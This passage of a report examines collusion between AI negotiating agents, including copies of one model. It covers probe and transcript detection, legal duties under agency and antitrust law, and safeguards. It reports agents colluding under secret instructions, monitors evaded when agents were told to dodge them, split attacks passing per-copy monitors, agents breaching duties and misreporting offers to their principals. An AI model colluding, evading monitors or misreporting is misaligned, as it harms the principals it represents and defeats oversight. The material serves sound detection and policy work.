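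*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) instead used the episodes that Shi and colleagues had released, in which the agents discussed their collusion openly. A simple program that counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89, which means it had an 89% chance of giving a randomly chosen collusive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

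Mohsin and Rahman also found that a judge can appear to detect collusion when it is only inferring it from the result. In their main experiment, committees of three to eight agents discussed a choice for four rounds and then voted. Some members had secret instructions to push the worse option. Two language models judged the transcripts and scored 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it. In a negotiation, the final price could similarly reveal the collusion, so a fair test should hide the price from the judge.

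In 57% of the attempts at collusion, none of the colluders argued publicly for the worse option before the vote. In those cases, even a skilled reader of the public discussion could have learned little from their arguments.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers inside a model as it writes. Its developer trains it on examples of collusive and honest agents, then uses it to score new ones. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions with four open-weight models and tested them on blackjack games in which one player secretly signalled the card count to another through table talk. The best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples, caught 11 of 20 collusive games.

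The probes did worse in other tests. On tasks such as code review and news framing, the best method for a Llama model caught only 38% of collusive runs at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of honest ones. On the approval task, where nobody had told the agents to collude, scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.73.

One explanation, from Mohsin and Rahman, is that in earlier tests every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. They added agents that received the same instructions and refused. The probe design of Rose and colleagues couldn't tell colluders from refusers (a score of 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

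The table shows how many attempts at collusion each method caught before the vote, with false alarms limited to 1%.

| Method | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Classifier that knows every member's public position | 5% |
| Probe design of Rose and colleagues, trained on the new data | 6% |
| Language models reading the discussion | 10% and 25% |
| Classifier using single words and word pairs | 20% |
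| Probe trained to separate willing from unwilling agents with identical instructions | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers among the honest examples | 86% |

The 86% figure should be read with caution, because the probe relied heavily on the instructions and private messages in the agents' contexts. When Mohsin and Rahman removed these, the probe's score for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe in the row above still scored 0.73, so an agent's decision does leave some trace apart from the instructions and messages.

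That is a serious limitation for tacit collusion between copies, where no one has given the agents secret instructions. In a further experiment closer to this case, Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned a model on colluders' replies, which put the goal into its weights, and then gave it an entirely honest prompt. The 86% probe separated this version from one fine-tuned on honest replies almost perfectly (0.995), but at its original threshold it also flagged 21% of the groups that used the honest version. The probe may also have detected a trace of the colluders' writing rather than a goal. And the experiment had an honest version for comparison, which a tester won't have if every copy of a model has the same tendency.

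Even a 1% false alarm rate is a problem when collusion is rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 deals are collusive. A probe that catches 86% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest deals raises 86 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are right. The threshold also needs to be reset for each kind of task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee votes and code review, its false alarm rate rose from 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. When agents knew about the monitor and were instructed to evade it, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 55%.

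### Who can run each test

A principal sees its own instructions, its agent's messages and the final terms. It usually doesn't know the other side's reservation price, and may not know which model the other side used. It can still run the pairing, instruction and identity tests in a simulation, because anyone can pay for access to the main commercial models. The results will apply to its real deals only to the extent that the simulated goods and prompts resemble the real ones.

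A platform that hosts the negotiations sees both sides' messages and every deal. If it also supplies the agents, it can run an experiment on real trades by assigning models at random and showing or hiding their names. Showing false names would deceive its customers' agents, so that test belongs in a simulation. To measure surplus, the platform also needs each side's reservation price, which principals may not want to disclose.

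When both agents use one provider's model, that provider may hold both sides' instructions, and it is normally the only party that can read a closed model's internal activity. When the agents come from different providers, each provider can see only its own agent's instructions and internal activity. Even a provider that hosts both agents may not know that their conversations belong to the same negotiation. Mohsin and Rahman describe an experiment by Makins and colleagues in which an attack split among several copies of a model got past monitors that checked each copy separately, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

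| Test | What the tester needs | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Four pairings, instructions, identity | Access to the models and control of the prompts | Anyone in a simulation, a platform in a live market |
| Competitive benchmark | Prices, costs and a model of demand | A regulator, or a platform with cost data |
| Forced price cut | Control of one seller's price and a record of rivals' prices | A cooperating seller |
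| Regret audit | One seller's prices, sales and price probabilities, and a range for its cost | The seller, or a regulator with its logs |
| Transcripts | Messages, and stated reasoning if available | A platform for messages, a provider for both |
| Internal activity | The model's activations during the negotiation | A provider, or whoever runs an open-weight model |

A provider also has an interest in the outcome, since evidence that copies of its model favour each other could drive customers to a rival. A platform could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing which conversations the provider examines and including some whose result the platform already knows, such as simulated deals between agents instructed to collude.

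## What the law requires and what safeguards are available

The law restricts people from acting for both the buyer and the seller, which is the position of a provider whose model represents both. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, says in section 8.03 that an agent may not deal with its principal on behalf of an adverse party. Consent can lift this restriction. In dual agency, for example, an estate agent may act for both the buyer and the seller if both know about it and agree. The agent must also deal fairly with each and disclose facts that would reasonably affect their judgement.

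Agency law governs what an agent owes its own principal, while antitrust law protects competition, mainly by forbidding agreements between competitors. An agent can break one without breaking the other. Sellers' agents that fix prices with each other break antitrust law, though they may be serving their principals faithfully. A seller's agent that secretly favours the buyer is disloyal and so breaks agency law, but it can do so without affecting any competitor.

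### Are two copies one agent?

Agency law was written for people and firms, and a comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. No court seems to have ruled on whether two copies of one model, each with its own instructions, count as one agent acting for both sides. A court would probably have to reason by analogy.

Two copies of a model that represent opposing parties could be compared to a single broker acting for both sides, because any habits left by training affect both sides of the deal. But each copy sees only its own principal's instructions, while a human broker acting for both sides knows both principals' secrets, which is much of the reason for restricting dual representation.

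The two agents can also be compared to two employees of one firm, with the provider as the firm. Property brokerages sometimes assign different salespeople to the buyer and the seller, and professional rules usually extend one lawyer's conflict of interest to the whole law firm. The provider trained the model behind both agents, may hold both sides' messages, and could profit by steering the deal. The comparison fits best when one company runs both agents as a service, as Anthropic did in *Project Deal*. When two businesses each pay for access to a model and write their own instructions, the comparison fits poorly because the provider has not agreed to represent either of them and may not know that they are dealing with each other.

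The copies might also be like a tool that two customers use. A buyer and a seller can't complain of a conflict of interest because they both use the same spreadsheet. This view is closest to the Restatement's comment, and a court would probably start with it. A seller whose agent accepted $800 despite a firm offer of $900 would then have to rely on the contract with the agent's supplier, or on consumer protection or product liability law. The comparison gets weaker as agents get more discretion, since a spreadsheet doesn't decide when to accept an offer.

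### Who would owe the duty

A model has no money and nobody can sue it, so any duty must fall on a person or company, most likely a company that offers to negotiate for someone. Li and Shi list several products that already do this, including Pine AI, which negotiates bills and handles other disputes by phone for its customers. If Pine's agent and a phone company's agent ran on the same model, Pine would have the clearest duty to its customer. The model's provider would probably have no duty to that customer unless it had also promised to act for them.

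In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a platform secretly instructs a shopper's agent to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. This kind of disloyalty doesn't depend on the agents being copies of the same model. The paper argues that developers should train agents to be loyal to their principals except where that would break the law, because helpfulness alone doesn't settle conflicts of interest.

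AI agents often breach agency-law duties even when the other side is not a language model. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, automatically checked negotiating agents for breaches of five duties (loyalty, obedience to the principal's authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence). The other side's economic behaviour followed fixed rules. Across all the models, agents breached at least one duty in 48% of agreements, and the rate for individual models ranged from 18% to 96%. When two copies of the same model negotiate, a breach is therefore weak evidence that their being copies caused it.

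The traditional rule on dual agency generally lets a principal cancel a deal made through an undisclosed dual agent without proving that the terms were worse. If courts applied this rule to copies of one model representing opposing parties, a principal would not need hundreds of test negotiations to win a case. But the rule would also let principals cancel many good deals, and two principals often can't know in advance that their agents run on the same model.

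### Competitors with a common supplier

The main American law against cartels is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains that each of these requires an agreement between two or more independent actors. Sellers that keep prices high merely by watching each other therefore mostly escape Section 1, and pricing agents that do the same probably would too.

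Competitors can also agree through a middleman. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, a central firm (the hub) makes an arrangement with each competitor (the spokes), and the competitors go along with a common plan. According to Hovenkamp, a software supplier that only collects sellers' figures and sends them back in aggregate is running an information exchange, which is often lawful, but the arrangement becomes price fixing if each seller also commits to charging the price the software recommends.

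The best-known case of this kind involves RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords supplied private data on applications, leases and occupancy, which RealPage used to recommend rents to competing landlords. The statement also describes "guardrails" in the software, rules that tended to push rents up. Each landlord had its own contract with RealPage, but the department argued that the landlords aligned their prices by agreeing to use software designed this way.

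A federal judge approved a settlement of the case in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case was still active at that point, according to WSOC-TV. In July, the department reached a further settlement with Willow Bridge, a property manager. In the renters' separate class action, a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements don't establish whether a court would have found the conduct illegal at trial.

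The government's settlement with RealPage sets separate rules for running a model and for training one. When RealPage's software recommends a rent, it generally can't use private data from competing properties. Private data used to train a model must be at least 12 months old and must not come from leases still in effect. Landlords must also be free to reject a recommendation.

The settlement takes into account that a shared model could pass one firm's private information to another through its training, even if neither firm sees the other's data.

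### One hotel program, two rulings

Using the same supplier does not by itself violate the Sherman Act. Judge Bea (2025) wrote that ruling in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the western states. Hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had adopted Cendyn's pricing software one by one over about a decade. The guests who sued argued that the separate licences had together raised room rates. They had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves.

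The court called the licences ordinary sales contracts that left every hotel free to set its own prices. It compared the software to a market research firm that several hotels hire. The hotels all learn what guests want and may all raise their prices as a result, but each still has a reason to compete for guests. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Two footnotes limit the ruling. In one, the court said its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. In the other, it left open whether a firm restrains trade when it hands binding pricing decisions to a third party. The second footnote matters for AI agents because an agent that sets prices or accepts offers without asking anyone does more than recommend. A court might still regard such an agent as the firm's own tool rather than a third party.

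In July 2026, the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, allowed a similar case against Atlantic City casino-hotels to go ahead. The software was the same, but the guests made different allegations, as Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) explains.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the hotels | Claim dropped on appeal | Alleged |
| Use of competitors' private data | Not alleged | Alleged |
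| Freedom to reject a recommended price | Hotels did not have to accept it | Overrides allegedly only in "need and extreme circumstances" |
| Result | Dismissed | Goes ahead |

Lawyers disagree about whether the Las Vegas and Atlantic City rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict that the Supreme Court might review. Arnold & Porter consider the rulings largely compatible, and the footnote on confidential information supports that view. Hovenkamp thinks the Las Vegas ruling was wrong because the hotels followed the recommendations most of the time. The Atlantic City ruling only allows the guests to try to prove their allegations.

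Suppose four laptop sellers independently choose agents that run on the same model, and all four agents hold out for $950 because the model tends to do so. Under the reasoning in *Gibson*, this appears lawful. The case against the sellers would be much stronger if the provider had trained the model on their recent private sales records, or if they had chosen the model because they knew their rivals would follow its prices too.

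### The UK position and state laws

The UK's competition authority set out its view in March 2026. The Competition and Markets Authority's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes four ways in which algorithms could lead to collusion:

- Competitors agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement. The authority found that two online poster sellers had done this on Amazon.
- Competitors exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm or data hub.
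- Each firm uses software that reacts predictably to the others, so that prices stay high without any communication.
- Advanced AI systems told to maximise profit learn to coordinate, although nobody intended it.

Agreeing to fix prices is plainly illegal, and sharing information through a supplier can be. Firms that use predictable software break the main UK prohibition only if their conduct amounts to an agreement or "concerted practice". But the UK competition authority can also investigate a whole market and remedy coordination without proving that the firms reached an understanding. Section 1 of the Sherman Act provides no such way to deal with tacit collusion.

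The authority advises firms to be careful when using the same algorithm as a competitor, to test how a model's prices respond to the wording of prompts, and to consider instructions against collusion. In experiments, such instructions had very uneven effects, and penalties imposed from outside the model worked better.

California's law, the broadest of any state, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any "common pricing algorithm", which Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes as a method, used by two or more persons, that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. According to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026), the law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or where someone coerces another person into adopting the recommended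 price. The law doesn't define coercion, so courts will have to define it. Civil fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut passes state antitrust statute* (2026). Hovenkamp reports that the law has already been used against software that sets prices at petrol stations.

New York and Connecticut have passed narrower laws against software that coordinates rents.

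### Why a bad bargain usually isn't an antitrust case

A buyer and a seller are supposed to reach an agreement, so the fact that they reached one doesn't prove collusion. They are also not competitors. If a laptop sells for $800 instead of $850, the buyer gains the $50 that the seller loses, and other sellers remain free to compete. An American court would look for harm to competition in a market, which one poor deal doesn't cause.

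California's law would probably not help the seller either. Although both sides use the same model, a general language model negotiating one sale may use no competitor data, and nobody has coerced the seller or formed a cartel.

The Sherman Act does cover some agreements between a firm and its customers, such as those that force a customer to buy one product to get another. If a provider steered thousands of deals to a payment service it owned, rival payment services might have a case. But the principals' complaint would still be about disloyalty, so it would fall mainly under agency, contract or consumer law.

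### Harm to shoppers without an agreement

Shoppers who buy through AI agents can end up worse off even when nobody has agreed to exploit them. In a January 2026 simulation of "vertical tacit collusion", Affonso let a shopping platform learn how to rank six products, while the sellers learned how much to pay for a high position and how far to tailor their descriptions to the shopper's agent.

| Who learned | Change in shoppers' surplus |
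|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Shoppers lost more than twice the 17.4% they would have lost if the two effects had just added up, because the platform and the sellers control different things. The ranking decides which products the agent favours for their position, and the descriptions work best on products near the top. When the platform ranked by quality, tailored descriptions helped shoppers, because the sellers of better products earned more per sale and could spend more on descriptions.

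The platform and the sellers each gain by exploiting the agent whatever the others do, even though the cost of bidding lowers the sellers' combined profits. They therefore need no threat of punishment to sustain this behavior, unlike competitors that keep prices high together. A law that prohibits only agreements would not apply to them.

The size of the harm depends heavily on Affonso's assumptions. The study used no language model, and its formula for the shopper's agent adds 0.90 to the score of any product in the top three positions. Quality and price together separate the best product from the worst by only about 0.05. Affonso chose the position effect to match tests in which real shopping agents picked from the top half of a list 77% of the time. When the agent had no such biases, the extra harm from learning together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7.

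The simulation also suggests that the platform's ranking rule is a place to intervene. When that rule was held fixed, the sellers' learning hurt shoppers only if payments alone decided the order. Learning still helped shoppers when quality counted for a third of the ranking. Affonso's proposed remedies include making platforms liable for designs that exploit agents and barring any one company from running the marketplace, the ranking and the shopper's agent together.

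### Safeguards for a two-sided negotiation

The law offers principals little protection, so they and the platforms they use may have to protect themselves. In the table, "untested" means that none of the bargaining experiments described so far tested the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Evidence from bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the model on each side | The other side can practise against it | Untested |
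| Use a different provider | The replacement may bargain worse | Mixed results |
| Keep the two sides' data apart | Harder to audit deals or find better ones | Untested |
| Check price limits outside the model | Can block good deals if the limit is out of date | Works for bad prices, not for disloyalty in general |
| Have a person approve the deal | Time and attention | Untested with real people |

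**Disclosure.** Dual agency requires disclosure, which a platform could easily provide by telling both principals which model each side uses. It should probably not tell the agents, because the information could lead them to collude, as the similarity scores did in the games run by Kundu and colleagues.

Disclosure also helps the other side prepare. A buyer who knows which model the seller uses can pay for access to it and rehearse the negotiation repeatedly. The closest existing requirement is in a New York law that makes businesses tell consumers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Violations carry a penalty of up to $1,000 each, according to the law firm Skadden. The law doesn't require anyone to disclose which model is negotiating for whom.

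**A different provider.** Switching providers removes any tie between copies, but it also changes how skilled the agent is. In Liu and Xu's supply contracts, a seller facing a GPT-5.2 buyer did best by using GPT-5.2 too. If the gaps were similar on a laptop sale with a $400 surplus, using Gemini-3-Pro instead would cost the seller about $20, and using Qwen3-Max would cost more than $110.

Mixing models sometimes helps. In the resource game run by Yao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini did better together than either did with a copy of itself when goals conflicted most. A principal should therefore choose an agent mainly for how well it bargains, and test it against the models it is likely to meet. If two principals both switch models to avoid a match, they could also end up with the same model again.

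One safeguard is to keep the two sides' data separate. The RealPage settlement is a useful model for this, although it was designed for competitors. While the agents negotiate, neither should have access to the other side's instructions, stored memories or past deals. The provider should also keep recent negotiations out of its training data, so that a later copy of the agent doesn't learn a regular seller's lowest price.

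Separation can't stop an agent from revealing a secret in its messages. In Liu's benchmark, a rule-based agent that captured 70% of the available surplus got nothing once it added one sentence disclosing its limit. Complete separation also prevents a mediator from finding trades that the negotiators miss, and it prevents an auditor from seeing both sides, which is necessary to tell whether a deal was good. A platform could reduce the auditing problem by giving an independent auditor both files after the deal closes.

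**Limits checked outside the model.** Ordinary software can refuse any deal that fails a simple test. For a seller, the test is

price − cost of any extras ≥ value of the best alternative

The laptop's seller would accept no less than $600, or $650 with fast delivery. If the seller receives a firm offer of $900, these minimums rise to $900 and $950, and somebody has to update them.

This kind of check stops obvious losses, such as those from the prices Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept in the experiment by Erdogan and colleagues. But on the one model Liu tested, neither a guard in the code nor a change to the prompt much increased the share of negotiations that succeeded without a breach of duty. One likely reason is that blocking a bad deal doesn't produce a good one or undo the disclosure of a secret.

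A price limit also doesn't affect whether the agent settles at $800 or $850 if both are within the limit. An agent that knows the limit may treat it as a target, as some buyers' agents did with their budgets. The principal could give the real limit only to the checking software and give the agent a stricter one. The agent then couldn't leak the real figure, although a patient counterpart might work it out from which deals the software refused.

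**Human approval.** A person reviewing a deal can spot a strange term, such as an escrow fee that nobody asked for, but may not notice a mediocre price. Participants in *Project Deal* rated the weaker model's deals as fair as the stronger model's. In Affonso's simulation, shoppers who overrode half of their agent's choices still lost 15.1%, down from 37.1% without overrides, though the simulated shoppers made their own choices without the agent's biases.

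Approval works only if the person sees accurate information, and agents in the negotiations run by Pan and colleagues sometimes misreported the other side's offer to their own principals. The platform should therefore show the actual offers alongside the agent's summary. Reading them takes time, which is reasonable for a supply contract but hard to justify for a used book. For small trades, checking a random sample would take less time and could still reveal an agent that regularly gives too much away.
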